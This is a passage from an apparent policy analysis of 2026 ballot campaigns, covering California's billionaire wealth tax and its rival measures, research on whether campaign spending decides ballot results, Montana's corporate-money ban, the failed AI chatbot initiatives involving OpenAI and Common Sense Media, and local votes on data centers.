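California's fight over Proposition 40, a wealth tax, was the most expensive of these campaigns. The measure's sponsor, the health workers' union Service Employees International Union-United Healthcare Workers West, wanted to replace the federal health care money the state was losing. The union estimated the loss at $100 billion over five years.

The measure would have imposed a one-time tax of 5 percent on the net worth of anyone worth more than $1 billion who lived in California on January 1, 2026. The tax would have been due in 2027, and taxpayers could have spread the payments over five years, according to the California Secretary of State's voter guide. Because the residency date came ten months before the vote, a billionaire who left after seeing the polls would still have owed it. About 90 percent of the revenue would have gone to health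 care and the rest to education and food assistance. The union expected the tax to raise about $100 billion, while the Legislative Analyst estimated only "tens of billions."

In June, Newsom refused the union's 2 percent offer while he gathered opponents of the tax that a Democratic governor could ally with, including the California Teachers Association, Planned Parenthood and the California Medical Association. CalMatters reported that Dave Regan, the union's president, said Newsom might still "pull some rabbit out of the hat" but did not expect him to. The deadline passed and the tax went to the voters.

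The opposition had started much earlier, in January, when Google co-founder Sergey Brin set up a committee called Building a Better California. By April 22 he had given $45 million to initiative campaigns, more than anyone else in the state, according to *Top 15 Contributors to California 2026 Citizen Initiative Campaigns (So Far)* (McCormick, 2026). By the election he had given the committee about $102 million.

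The committee used some of that early money to put two rival constitutional amendments on the ballot. If voters had approved Proposition 40 and either rival had passed with more votes, the tax would have been void. Proposition 41 would have required audits of programs paid for by certain new taxes. KGTV's *California voters reject Proposition 41, AP reports* (2026) adds that some tax measures would have needed a state audit before they could go to voters. Proposition 42 bars new state taxes on personal property, which includes business holdings, intellectual property and financial assets, and blocks most taxes from applying retroactively.

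The rival measures gave the opponents three chances to win. As an invented example, say the tax had a 50 percent chance of passing and, if it passed, a 40 percent chance of losing to at least one rival. The chance that billionaires would owe the tax would then be 30 percent. A sponsor facing this defense has to win the vote, and by a larger margin than the alternatives.

Most of the money for the campaign against the tax itself arrived late. On August 2 the union's committee had $31.4 million, and the committees formed against Proposition 40 had $11.3 million, according to the California Secretary of State (2026). The opponents' main committee had only $200,000 then but ended with $158.8 million, nearly all of it from Building a Better California. The union had raised 97 percent of its final total by August.

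The usual headline figures are $378.4 million against $33.5 million, a ratio of more than 11 to 1. *Silicon Valley's richest outspent supporters more than 10 to one* (Hong, 2026) takes both numbers from CalMatters. The $378.4 million covers the campaign against the tax, Proposition 40, and the campaigns for the two rival measures. On Proposition 40 alone the ratio was about 5 to 1, though the union also had to fight the rival measures with the same $33.5 million. The FPPC later counted $388.2 million for all three campaigns.

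The $378.4 million the donors spent is less than half a percent of the $100 billion at stake, so the spending paid off for them as a group if it lowered the tax's chance of taking effect by half a percentage point. Fortune estimated that Brin alone would owe about $13 billion if the measure passed, so his $102 million was worthwhile if it lowered that chance by 0.8 points. The union had no comparable reason to keep spending, because the revenue would have gone to the state and its patients, not to the union's treasury. We should expect lopsided spending when one side's gains are spread over millions of people and the other side's losses fall on about 200.

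Not every billionaire fought the proposed wealth tax. Mark Zuckerberg said he would stay in California for eight years and made a deal with Meta that would have let him pay the tax without losing his ownership stake, according to ABC News' *California voters reject measure to tax the wealth of billionaires* (2026).

### What the money paid for

The groups named on the campaigns mostly gave little of the money. The main opposition committee named doctors, teachers and small businesses in its title. The California Medical Association gave it $100,000 and Planned Parenthood's California affiliates gave about $34,000, while Building a Better California gave $158.5 million. Police and firefighters' unions were the public face of Proposition 42. *California billionaires faced down a tax and won new protections* (Yu, Hwang and Kuang, 2026) describes ads and mailers that presented the measure as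 protection for pensions and retirement accounts. The police association gave $150,000, just under 0.1 percent of that campaign's money.

These groups had their own reasons for opposing the tax. Planned Parenthood and the doctors worried about how the state would divide the revenue and what would happen to its budget if the richest taxpayers left. Some Democrats with no financial stake in the tax also opposed it. But without the donors' money, far fewer voters would have heard from them.

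Some of the most effective ads against Proposition 40 attacked its amendment clause, a kind of clause found in most California initiatives. The clause let two-thirds of the legislature amend the tax as long as the change was consistent with the measure's purposes and furthered them. The ads claimed that politicians would use it to tax ordinary people's retirement savings. *Prop. 40's failure points to the tax California already pays*, an opinion column (Baig, 2026), suggested that the union may have doomed its own campaign by including the clause. According to *Sergey Brin’s $102 million helped sink California’s billionaire tax* (Wallace, 2026), the tax would have applied to retirement savings only if they belonged to billionaires and were in Roth IRAs or similar accounts above $10 million.

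Leaving the clause out would have made drafting mistakes hard to fix, as with Proposition 22. But the flexibility that makes a law workable also lets opponents argue that nobody knows what it will become.

Proposition 40 was losing 52.8 percent to 47.2 when the Associated Press called the result on November 9. In the AP's voter poll, a majority of voters under 30 supported the tax, while about 7 in 10 voters 65 and over opposed it. Voters from households earning under $100,000 split about evenly. San Francisco and Los Angeles counties voted yes, and Santa Clara County, the center of Silicon Valley, voted no.

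Voters rejected Proposition 41 as well. Proposition 42's share of the vote fell from 54 percent with nearly 60 percent of votes counted to 51.6 percent with about 83 percent counted. By November 13, when the AP said it was set to pass, its lead was down to 2.6 points with 96 percent counted, according to Political Wire's *California Voters Pass Ban On Wealth Taxes* (2026).

It is unclear whether spending defeated the tax, though Baig wrote that "We won't need much analysis to identify what swayed voters", meaning fear and confusion paid for by the rich. The tax lost by 5.6 points, so the campaign against it was decisive if it turned about 3 voters in every 100 from yes to no, which is plausible for a campaign that size. But an earlier poll, reported in the Washington Examiner's *Majority of California voters don’t back proposed wealth tax, poll shows*, had already found no majority for the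 tax, and Newsom's opposition would have cost it votes even if Brin had spent nothing.

The same electorate approved another tax on the rich, Proposition 3 (Hwang, Yu and Kuang, 2026, *Tax the rich — sometimes. California voters sent mixed signals with ballot measures*). It extended an existing tax on high incomes. Its supporters, mainly teachers' unions, raised about $80 million, and no opposing committee raised enough to appear on the FPPC's list. Voters may be willing to tax the rich when the rich do not fight back, but Proposition 3 also continued a tax that people already knew, on income rather than assets. Its opponents may have stayed away because they expected to lose.

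The best comparison is between measures that the same donors paid for in the same weeks. Building a Better California spent almost as much to defeat Proposition 40 ($158.5 million) as to pass Proposition 42 ($159.2 million). It won both campaigns, with a larger margin against Proposition 40. It also spent $59 million supporting Proposition 41, more than its opponents had for all three measures combined, but Proposition 41 failed. Spending on Yes campaigns therefore helped pass at most one of the two rival measures, and their subjects differ too much to attribute the different results to the budgets. A ban on taxing savings is easier to explain in an ad than an audit requirement for special taxes.

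The union says it will put a tax on the ballot again in 2028 if patients are not protected. Yu and colleagues describe Proposition 42 as an immediate disadvantage for that plan. The legal obstacle for the union is smaller than it sounds, because Proposition 40 was already a constitutional amendment, and a new one could include a clause overriding Proposition 42 without needing more signatures than any constitutional amendment does. Proposition 42 restricts the legislature more. Its donors built it to stop one tax, but it will stay in force until voters remove it, so Democratic leaders who wanted to tax wealth in some other way can no longer do it with a bill and would have to ask voters to change the constitution first.

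The 14 propositions on the California ballot together cost nearly $1 billion, which Ceres Courier's *How the state voted on 14 propositions* calls the most ever spent on state ballot measures.

### Why comparing budgets misleads

Both sides of a ballot campaign spend heavily when the vote looks close. A sponsor whose measure is safely ahead has little reason to buy advertising, and opponents with no hope of winning tend to save their money. A simple comparison of budgets and results therefore can't isolate the effect of spending, because the expected result also influences how much each side spends.

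In a hypothetical example, one measure starts with 60 percent support, its sponsor spends nothing, and it passes with 60 percent. Another starts at 46 percent, its sponsor spends $20 million, which raises support by 6 points, and it passes with 52 percent. The spending decided the second election, but someone comparing only budgets and results would conclude that it lowered support by 8 points. Such comparisons can also make spending look more effective than it is when donors prefer to back likely winners.

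This probably explains a finding that political scientists accepted for years. Studies comparing spending with results across many measures found that money spent against an initiative often defeated it, while money spent in favor had little effect. Elisabeth Gerber argued in a 1999 book that business groups could use money to block measures but had trouble passing their own. Companies were therefore advised never to pay for a Yes campaign if they could avoid it. Uber and its allies paid for one anyway in 2020 and won.

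To try to get around the problem, Thomas Stratmann's *Is Spending More Potent For or Against a Proposition?* (2006) compares how different California counties voted on the same proposition. Statewide campaigns buy more ads in some television markets than in others, so some counties see more advertising about a measure than others do. Comparing votes on the same proposition controls for its overall popularity, and Stratmann also accounted for each county's general voting habits. He found that advertising by both sides had a significant effect, and that Yes ads were at least as effective as No ads.

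Campaigns may buy more ads in markets where they expect voters to be persuadable. If so, the estimates measure advertising's effect on those voters, and its effect on others could be smaller.

De Figueiredo, Ji and Kousser (2011), in *Financing Direct Democracy*, used a different method on California propositions from 1976 to 2004. They argued that the old finding arose because proponents spend more when their measure is in trouble. To correct for this, they used instrumental variables, a technique that looks for something that changes how much a campaign spends but has no other connection with how people vote. Any differences in the vote that accompany those changes in spending should then be due to the spending. They found that spending in favor of a citizen initiative substantially raised its chances of passing, and that spending against it substantially lowered them.

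That design assumes the instrument affects the vote only through spending, which nobody can fully prove. The paper also includes a check that does not rely on this assumption. For a subset of the measures, the three researchers had early polls, so they could measure how support changed from its starting point as each side spent, and they found the same result.

Rogers and Middleton (2015), in *Are Ballot Initiative Outcomes Influenced by the Campaigns of Independent Groups?*, avoided the problem by running an experiment. Before Oregon's November 2008 election, which had a long list of measures, a political group mailed voters a guide recommending how to vote on them. The researchers randomly chose which precincts would receive it, and the program reached about 18 percent of the state's households. Because the choice was random, the two sets of precincts should have voted alike without the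 guide. The researchers compared official precinct results, so they didn't have to rely on polls.

The mail didn't change turnout, but it raised support for measures the guide endorsed and lowered support for those it opposed. This is the strongest evidence that campaigns can win Yes votes. However, it comes from a single sender's mail program in one state, on a ballot where many voters probably welcomed advice. It also measures the effect of adding one piece of mail to an ordinary campaign, and another ad from a company that already advertises heavily may do much less.

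The three studies agree that the old asymmetry is mostly an illusion. They don't give a price per vote that applies to a $160 million campaign, which is far larger than most of the campaigns they cover. But one can still calculate how large an effect money would need to have had to decide a given result.

This estimate assumes that each doubling of one side's spending advantage moves a fixed number of points from one side to the other. Returns therefore diminish, because going from $10 million to $20 million has the same effect as going from $80 million to $160 million. A 5 to 1 advantage is about 2.4 doublings. Proposition 40 finished 2.8 points short of half, so with equal budgets it would have passed if each doubling moved at least 1.2 points. The table shows the same calculation for three other California campaigns, including the 2012 vote on genetically modified food discussed below.

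| Campaign | Spending advantage of the winner | Winner's share above 50% | Points per doubling needed for money to have decided it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposition 22 (2020) | 11 to 1 | 8.6 | 2.5 |
| Proposition 40 (2026) | 5 to 1 | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| Food labeling (2012) | 5 to 1 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Proposition 42 (2026) | 5 to 1 | 1.3 | 0.6 |

Spending explains the bottom two results more convincingly than it explains Proposition 22. The companies' resources may still have mattered more to Proposition 22 than the ratio suggests, because campaign contributions don't include Uber's messages in its own app or its threat to leave the state. For Proposition 40, the required effect is an upper limit because the union had to divide its money among three measures.

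### How a large lead disappears

In 2012 California voters considered Proposition 37, which would have required labels on food made from genetically modified crops. In September the USC Dornsife/Los Angeles Times poll found 61 percent of voters in favor and 25 percent against. Monsanto, DuPont and large food companies then paid for a heavy advertising campaign against it. Opponents spent about $46 million and supporters about $9 million. In late October the same poll found 44 percent in favor and 42 percent against, and on Election Day the measure lost with 48.6 percent of the vote.

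The ads attacked the labeling measure itself and made little effort to persuade people that genetically modified food was good. They warned of higher grocery bills and of lawsuits, since private individuals could have sued over missing labels. They also mocked the exemptions for restaurant food and for meat from animals raised on modified feed. Each exemption had a reason, but a viewer with 30 seconds to think could easily conclude that the law was written badly or for a special interest. A voter who likes the idea of a measure but distrusts its text has good reason to vote no and wait for a better one.

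Support often falls during a campaign even without so much opposition money, because many people say yes to a pollster's one-sentence summary before they have thought about the subject. So the $46 million may not have caused all of the 17-point drop between September and October. But the drop fits what de Figueiredo and colleagues found when they followed measures from their early polls. Labeling measures also lost narrowly in Washington State in 2013 and in Oregon in 2014, and the industry far outspent supporters both times. The Oregon measure failed by 837 votes out of about 1.5 million.

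Opponents could make the same attacks on any initiative that imposes safety duties on AI companies and lets people sue over them. The initiative would need exemptions they could criticize, perhaps for small developers or academic researchers, and they could warn that its private right of action would lead to lawsuits. A sponsor whose September poll shows 61 percent support should treat that as the high point.

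Support for right to repair held up in 2020 even though carmakers had $26 million and a frightening argument against it. Its supporters had as much money as the carmakers, whereas supporters of food labeling had one dollar for every five their opponents had. That difference is probably at least as important as the merits of the two arguments, because voters have less reason to fall back on voting No when a sponsor can answer an attack ad within days.

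### Montana's ban on corporate money

In November 2026 Montana voters approved Initiative 194, known as the Montana Plan, which bars companies, nonprofits and other "artificial persons" from giving money to campaigns or political action committees. A company that breaks the rule loses its right to do business in the state. Montana is the second state to take this approach, after Hawaii. The initiative got more than 65 percent of about 454,000 votes, according to *Voters Lead a Backlash Against the Oligarchy* (Baratta and Wimbish, 2026).

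The Supreme Court protected companies' spending on ballot questions in *Bellotti* and their independent spending on candidates in *Citizens United* (2010). In 2012 it struck down Montana's 1912 ban on corporate spending. The new law tries to avoid these rulings by relying on the states' power to create corporations and decide what powers they have. A state that never grants corporations the power to spend on politics can argue that it has not restricted anyone's speech.

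Courts may not accept the distinction between punishing corporations for how they spend money and changing their power to spend it. Opponents can argue that a state may not make a company give up a constitutional right as a condition of its charter, and that a rule designed to produce the result *Citizens United* forbids is unconstitutional however it is phrased. Massachusetts made a related argument about the special status of corporations in *Bellotti* and lost. Supporters can reply that the earlier laws left corporations with a general power to spend money and punished one use of it, whereas Montana is changing the power itself. No state has tested that argument at the Supreme Court.

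If such laws survive, and if states apply them to ballot measure committees as well as candidates' campaigns, spending on ballot measures would look very different from the spending described in this section, though not always in ways the laws' supporters would want. Under such laws, the companies behind Proposition 22 could not have funded their own campaign, and Airbnb could not have funded its campaigns in San Francisco and Jersey City.

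A Montana-style ban on ballot measure spending by artificial persons, including corporations and unions, would not have affected Brin's $102 million, provided that he could still spend it directly or pool it with other individuals' money. It would have blocked the $31.8 million that the health workers' union gave from three accounts to support Proposition 40, the billionaire tax. The campaign for the tax had $32.4 million in total, so it would have been left with roughly $600,000.

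In a contest over AI, the same rule would stop OpenAI or Google from paying for a campaign, but their founders, investors and best-paid employees could still pay for one. It would also stop the unions, nonprofits and advocacy groups that have usually paid for the other side. A safety campaign would have to find its own rich donors or collect many small donations.

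## The first statewide AI measures, 2025 and 2026

No AI company has yet fought a statewide ballot campaign through to a vote. OpenAI came closest, in a California dispute with Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates media for families and lobbies on children's safety. Each filed an initiative on children's use of chatbots in late 2025. They merged the two in January 2026 and shelved the merged measure in February without submitting any signatures. Seven months later, Governor Newsom signed SB 1119, which covers many of the same issues.

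### From a veto to a petition

In the autumn of 2025, Newsom had two chatbot bills to consider. He signed SB 243, by Senator Steve Padilla, which requires companies to have a protocol for companion chatbot users who express suicidal thoughts. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind the user every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human. According to the bill text in LegiScan's *CA SB243*, anyone injured by a violation can sue.

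Newsom vetoed the other bill, AB 1064, which Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan wrote and Common Sense Media sponsored. It would have barred companies from offering companion chatbots to anyone under 18 unless the chatbots were "not foreseeably capable" of certain behavior, such as encouraging self-harm or engaging in sexually explicit talk.

That standard is very hard for a language model to meet, because its answers vary and a company can make harmful ones rare but can't rule them out. If a chatbot gives a child a harmful answer once in 100,000 conversations and has a million conversations with children a day, the company should expect ten such answers daily and could hardly call them unforeseeable. Trade groups argued that the only safe way to comply would be to shut out all minors. In his veto message, reproduced in California Legislature's *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), Newsom agreed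 that the bill might "unintentionally lead to a total ban". He also promised to work with legislators on another bill the next year.

On October 22, Jim Steyer, Common Sense Media's chief executive, filed an initiative called the California Kids AI Safety Act. MultiState noted that it reused much of the vetoed bill's language, but it was broader than the bill. According to the Legislative Analyst's Office (2025), it would have banned AI products that pose an "unacceptable risk" to children, set up a system of state-certified auditors, banned smartphones during school time, and created new rights to sue both AI and social media companies. The office estimated that it would cost the state up to tens of millions of dollars a year, with some or all of that offset by fees and penalties.

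### OpenAI's first measure

On December 5, Thomas Hiltachk, a Sacramento lawyer, filed a competing initiative for OpenAI. The *AI Companion Chatbot Safety Act* (Hiltachk, 2025) reproduced SB 243, which was due to take effect in less than a month, so the initiative would have given companies no new duties.

The measure would also have made the provisions of SB 243 harder to amend. Legislators can now change them by ordinary bill, but if voters had enacted the same words, changes would have needed a two-thirds vote and would have had to further the measure's purposes. The measure also named Common Sense Media's initiative and provided that if both passed, the one with fewer votes would be void. If 60 percent of voters had approved OpenAI's measure and 58 percent the other, California would have kept the law it already had, even though a majority had voted for a stricter one.

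The stated justification for all this, in the measure's findings, was that "opponents of AI" were trying to block SB 243 before it took effect. That was a poor description of the Common Sense initiative, which would have widened SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot. The Legislative Analyst noted that the initiative's damages would have been in addition to those available under the existing law.

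### The merger

OpenAI and Common Sense Media announced a joint measure, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act, on January 9, 2026. OpenAI accepted several duties that SB 243 doesn't impose. Companies would have had to estimate users' ages, assess risks to children every year, pay for independent audits and stop showing minors targeted advertising. Common Sense Media gave up the school smartphone ban, the ban on chatbots capable of sexually explicit talk with minors, and the right of families to sue over the measure's new duties.

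Common Sense Media (2026) said it wrote the merged text, but the sponsors filed it as an amendment to OpenAI's initiative. The 35-day window for amending Common Sense's October filing had closed in November, and OpenAI's window was about to close when they filed the amendment on January 8. A new filing would have delayed the petition until about mid-March, so using OpenAI's was the practical choice. But Hiltachk, as the proponent on OpenAI's filing, had the legal power to withdraw it.

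The merged measure was a statute that needed 546,651 signatures, although CalMatters reported that it would amend the constitution and needed 874,641. The measure's text, *Parents & Kids Safe AI Act* (2026), amends the Business and Professions Code, and its official title, reproduced in Ballotpedia's *California AI Companion Chatbot Regulations Initiative (2026)*, ends with "Initiative statute." Redwood City Pulse's reprint of the CalMatters story, *OpenAI, children's advocates join forces on initiative to protect kids from chatbots* (2026), gave the lower figure. CalMatters added a note that it had corrected the signature count, so it seems to have replaced the right figure with the wrong one.

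Padilla objected to the measure partly because he thought it would put chatbot rules into the constitution, where the legislature couldn't change them without another public vote. In fact, the legislature could have amended the law by a two-thirds vote of each house, provided that the change furthered the law's purposes. Common Sense's original initiative had required only a majority, according to Ballotpedia's *Five ballot initiatives filed in California to regulate artificial intelligence*, so on this point the merged measure followed OpenAI's text.

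### The five texts

GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) contains the full text of SB 1119, the law Newsom eventually signed. The table compares it with the four earlier texts. The penalties for AB 1064 come from *Too Much Chatter* (Singer, Stempson and colleagues, 2025), a law firm's summary.

| | AB 1064 (vetoed) | Common Sense Media's initiative | OpenAI's initiative | Merged initiative | SB 1119 (law) |
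|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main rule | No companion chatbot for under-18s if it could foreseeably cause listed harms | No AI products that pose an "unacceptable risk" to under-18s | Same as SB 243 | Risk assessments, safeguards and parental controls | Similar to the merged initiative, plus default time limits |
| Lawsuits by families | Yes, for damages | Yes, for three times actual damages or $5,000 per violation (up to $1 million per child), whichever is greater | Yes, for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | Not over the new duties | Yes, for actual damages, over the main safety duties |
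| Age checks | From 2027, company must reasonably determine that a user is not a child | None in the Legislative Analyst's summary | None | Age estimation, with protective settings if age is unclear | Age signal from the user's device, or child protections for everyone |
| Independent audits | None | Yes, by state-certified auditors, with public summaries | None | Every year, with confidential reports to the attorney general | Every two years, the first by 2029 |
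| Public enforcement | Attorney general, up to $25,000 per violation | State Department of Justice, $25,000 per violation | None specified | Attorney general only, up to $1,000 per violation, or $10,000 if willful | Attorney general and local prosecutors, up to $5,000 per child, or $15,000 if intentional |
| Later changes | Ordinary bill | Majority vote | Two-thirds vote, if the change furthers its purposes | Two-thirds vote, if the change furthers its purposes | Ordinary bill |

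The right to sue varied most. Suppose a family proves that a company's missing safeguards caused their child $100,000 in harm. Common Sense's original initiative would have let them recover $300,000. SB 1119 allows $100,000 plus legal fees. The merged initiative gave the attorney general "exclusive authority" to enforce the new duties, so the family could have sued only under the older rules in SB 243 or under general law such as negligence. Axios' *OpenAI and kids' safety advocates team up on California ballot measure* reported that the merger had dropped the private right of action, which is true of the new duties but not of those in SB 243.

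The merged text also stated that its enforcement clause did not stop a child or parent from suing individually under other state laws, but it did not say the same of class actions. A company could have used this omission to argue that families could not sue together.

SB 1119 limits lawsuits differently. Families must show actual harm, which must be serious distress if it is emotional and more than $1,000 if it is financial. They can sue over crisis protocols, default settings, notices and harmful outputs, but not over a missing audit or a poor risk assessment.

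The public penalties are hard to compare because the texts count violations differently. If a company negligently leaves out a safeguard and 1,000 children are affected, SB 1119 allows a penalty of up to $5 million. The merged initiative didn't define a violation, so a court could have treated the omission as one violation and fined the company $1,000, or counted each child and fined it $1 million.

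SB 1119 has weaker audit requirements than the merged initiative. Audits are less frequent, and companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032. But SB 1119 protects children from more kinds of harm. The initiative dealt mainly with "severe harm", which it defined as significant physical injury from suicide, attempted suicide, self-harm or threats of violence. SB 1119 also covers severe psychological harm, invasions of privacy, unlawful discrimination and financial harm.

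### Did OpenAI use a weak measure to displace a strong one?

The merged measure drew more organized opposition from children's advocates than from the technology industry. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy (CITED) and Tech Oversight California, which had sponsored earlier technology bills, sent legislators a letter arguing that the measure's definition of severe harm ignored mental and emotional distress and would shield companies from liability for it, according to LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates*. John Bennett of CITED also objected that Common Sense Media had left its lobbying allies out of its negotiations with OpenAI.

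Bennett also objected to the tactics. Sponsors usually file a very strong measure and use it to negotiate with the legislature, as they did with the 2018 privacy initiative. Common Sense Media made its concessions before negotiations with legislators began. After January 9, OpenAI had little to fear from the vote because it supported the measure that voters would see.

In March a broader coalition sent OpenAI a letter asking it to withdraw the measure. EPIC (2026), a privacy advocacy group that signed the letter, wrote that the initiative "was designed to protect OpenAI, not children". By then, at least seven families had sued OpenAI over teenagers' suicides and psychiatric hospitalizations. The sponsors had already paused the campaign, but the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted in an analysis that their ballot committee remained open. Hiltachk could in theory have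 revived the petition until the signature deadline.

Common Sense Media didn't answer the criticisms point by point. It told KQED that the measure would be the strongest youth AI safety law in the country, whether voters or legislators passed it. Steyer argued publicly that rival measures would confuse voters, and said he would use whichever route got rules into law. He told reporters that he would prefer a quick bill because it "would save us a lot of money". Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, said that the company gained credibility from the partnership. KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot* reported that he called that trust important for OpenAI's "societal license" to operate, and that OpenAI's lobbyists had worked against AB 1064.

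The critics are right about the December filing, which added no duties, named the measure it was meant to override and would have made the existing law harder to change. It also gave OpenAI something to trade, and Common Sense Media gave up a great deal in return. The critics' case against the merged version is more mixed, because OpenAI accepted audits and age checks that neither SB 243 nor AB 1064 as passed would have required in that form. If OpenAI had only wanted to stop the strong initiative, it could have kept its own measure and spent money on the campaign.

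Bennett thought the two-thirds rule would make the law difficult, perhaps impossible, to strengthen. The later votes on SB 1119 suggest that a two-thirds majority was achievable. The bill passed the Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4, when two-thirds would have been 27 and 54. The requirement that changes further the measure's purposes was a bigger obstacle. The stated purposes included enforcement by the attorney general, so a company could have argued in court that a new right for families to sue contradicted them.

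### Whether the threat produced SB 1119

Padilla introduced SB 1119 on February 17, 2026, a week after the state cleared the merged initiative for signature gathering. The timing is weak evidence of a connection, because the legislature's deadline for new bills fell that week.

The bill's wording is better evidence of the initiative's influence. Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) describes the bill as an attempt to build on the initiative's framework. The bill and the initiative both define a child safety policy as a public document describing how a company reduces the risks it has identified. They also both tell companies to keep chatbots from asking children for gifts or purchases "framed as necessary to maintain the relationship". The initiative clearly influenced what the law says, but there might have been a law without it.

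The ballot threat was also much weaker than Mactaggart's in 2018, when he had about 625,000 signatures and a deadline three days away. The 2026 sponsors had submitted no signatures, and they had paused before legislators added the detailed provisions to SB 1119 on March 25, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1119* (2026). SB 1119 also does not depend on the withdrawal of an initiative, whereas AB 375 took effect only because Mactaggart withdrew his. The legislature passed SB 1119 on August 31, after the June 25 deadline for putting the measure on the November ballot.

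The legislature didn't need much persuading. It had passed the stricter AB 1064 in 2025, but Newsom vetoed it. In his veto message, before anyone had filed an initiative, he promised a new bill. SB 1119 also met his main objection by requiring "reasonable measures" to prevent harmful answers, whereas AB 1064 would have required a chatbot that could not foreseeably give them.

Adam Raine's death probably mattered too. Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him and discouraged him from seeking help. Legislators named SB 1119 "Adam's Law", and *A Victory for Children*, from Senator Steve Padilla's office, credits families along with lawmakers and safety experts. But his death and the lawsuit came before Newsom's veto of AB 1064, so they can't fully explain why Newsom signed a bill a year later. Pressure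 on the companies kept growing in the meantime. In December 2025, 42 state attorneys general wrote to the major chatbot companies about harm to children and called for independent audits, among other safeguards.

The ballot threat may have made business groups more willing to accept a bill. In April, CalChamber's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026), a coalition letter, opposed the bill unless legislators amended it but still called it "an important step in the right direction". The coalition welcomed handling the subject in the legislature rather than on the ballot, though it had a reason to say so, since it was asking legislators for changes.

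Correspondence from January to March 2026 between the bill's authors, Newsom's office and the two sponsors would help separate these explanations. If the sponsors paused because someone promised them a bill, the initiative did more than supply wording. An early draft of the bill would be just as useful, because if legislators had already written the audit and risk assessment rules before January 8, the initiative may have borrowed from those rules.

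Comparing states would test whether the threat of a ballot measure was necessary. New York has no statewide initiative process, yet according to the Assembly committee's July analysis, it had recently passed a chatbot bill based on AB 1064's language. One state is weak evidence, but if states without initiatives pass similar laws about as often as states with them, the threat probably has little effect on whether such laws pass.

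The bill's later changes are less useful as a test. The version that legislators published on June 25, the last day the initiative could have qualified, allowed punitive damages and required yearly audits. The final law does neither. Ordinary lobbying at the end of the session is a simpler explanation than the end of the initiative threat, though both could explain the weaker bill, because the merged initiative would not have given families punitive damages either.

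On this evidence, the legislature would probably have passed some chatbot law in 2026 without the initiative. In April, while the campaign was on hold, Assemblymember Buffy Wicks's office (2026) listed a private right of action among the provisions of SB 1119 and a parallel bill. Legislators had thus restored what Common Sense Media had traded away, and Common Sense Media backed the new legislation. If OpenAI hoped the merged measure would limit how far legislators went, the company did not succeed, because the final law allows larger penalties and lawsuits by families.

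### Measures aimed at OpenAI's structure

Three other California filings targeted AI developers, particularly OpenAI. OpenAI began as a nonprofit and moved its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. According to CalMatters, the attorneys general of California and Delaware accepted the change after OpenAI agreed to place roughly 25 percent of its assets in a nonprofit.

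Poornima Ramarao, working with the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity, filed an initiative that could have undone this. Her son, Suchir Balaji, had worked at OpenAI before his death in November 2024. Her measure would have created a state board that could reverse nonprofits' conversions to for-profit companies, including any since January 1, 2024. It would also have required "charitable research organizations" to keep using their assets for the original charitable purpose, even after transferring them to another entity.

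The campaign published an open letter asking Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Jeff Bezos and other wealthy people for money. Qualifying a California initiative in 2024 cost an average of $15.08 per required signature, according to Ballotpedia. At that rate, qualifying a 2026 statute would cost about $8.2 million. The measure did not qualify for the November ballot.

Alexander Oldham filed two initiatives on December 1. One would have required AI companies to submit plans for serving the public to a new commission in the state's Department of Justice for approval. The other, which came closer to a general AI safety law than any other 2026 filing, would have created an independent commission to license and audit AI companies and approve or deny increases in their systems' capabilities. Each company would have needed a plan for how people would monitor its AI and shut it down. Oldham withdrew both.

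### Colorado's Initiative 370

Colorado legislative staff received a proposal called the *Colorado Self-Executing AI Regulation Statute* (2026) on March 19, 2026. To keep its text from going out of date as the technology changed, its rules would have taken effect only after AI use in the state reached certain levels. The first level was a single system with more than 100,000 interactions a day with Colorado residents, and a later one was a statewide total of 10 million. Passing each level would have triggered reports to legislators, then public notices, and finally the regulations.

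A trigger of this kind could work if it measured something relevant to the danger. Daily interactions measure popularity, so a widely used homework helper would meet the trigger before a far more capable system with few users. Under the final trigger, the regulations would have started when a state board decided that AI infrastructure was "fully mature".

The drafting would have caused trouble sooner, because the text never explains what CCPAME, the body meant to run the system, stands for, and several of its rules refer to other proposals as "Bill 1" and "Bill 3". Voters would have been approving rules they couldn't read in the measure. Even a well-drafted version would have had limited force, because Colorado's legislature can amend or repeal an initiative statute by ordinary bill. The proposal did not reach the ballot.

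### Why none reached voters

The California sponsors started late. Common Sense Media filed on October 22, so its petition could not have been ready until about December 26, 112 days before the state's recommended April 17 deadline for submitting signatures. The sponsors of the merged measure had only 66 days. They would have needed about 8,300 valid signatures a day to reach the minimum, or about 9,100 a day to qualify from a sample check without a full count.

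The delay was partly unavoidable, since Common Sense Media was responding to a veto. In odd-numbered years, a California governor can take until mid-October to decide on bills. A sponsor who waits for that decision before pursuing a measure for the next November ballot has already lost about three months for preparing and circulating a petition.

A late start doesn't have to end a campaign. Uber filed its measure on lawyers' fees on October 3, only 19 days before Common Sense Media filed, and submitted almost 1.4 million signatures. Uber was ready to spend tens of millions of dollars on something it could not get from the legislature. OpenAI could presumably have paid for signatures too, but by February legislators were preparing to act, so it had little reason to pay for a vote on rules that a bill might impose anyway. Ramarao, by contrast, wanted something that neither the legislature nor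 the attorney general seemed willing to do, but her campaign was still asking for money.

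## Local votes on data centers in 2026

No statewide AI measure reached voters in 2026, but people in dozens of towns voted on data centers, which house computer servers and their power and cooling equipment. Demand from AI has led companies to build very large ones, known as hyperscale data centers. On November 3, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers. The side that wanted tighter limits won 40 of them, according to the Ballotpedia analysis *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026). It had also won all six local votes held earlier in the year, for a total of 46 out of 47.

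### What the count includes

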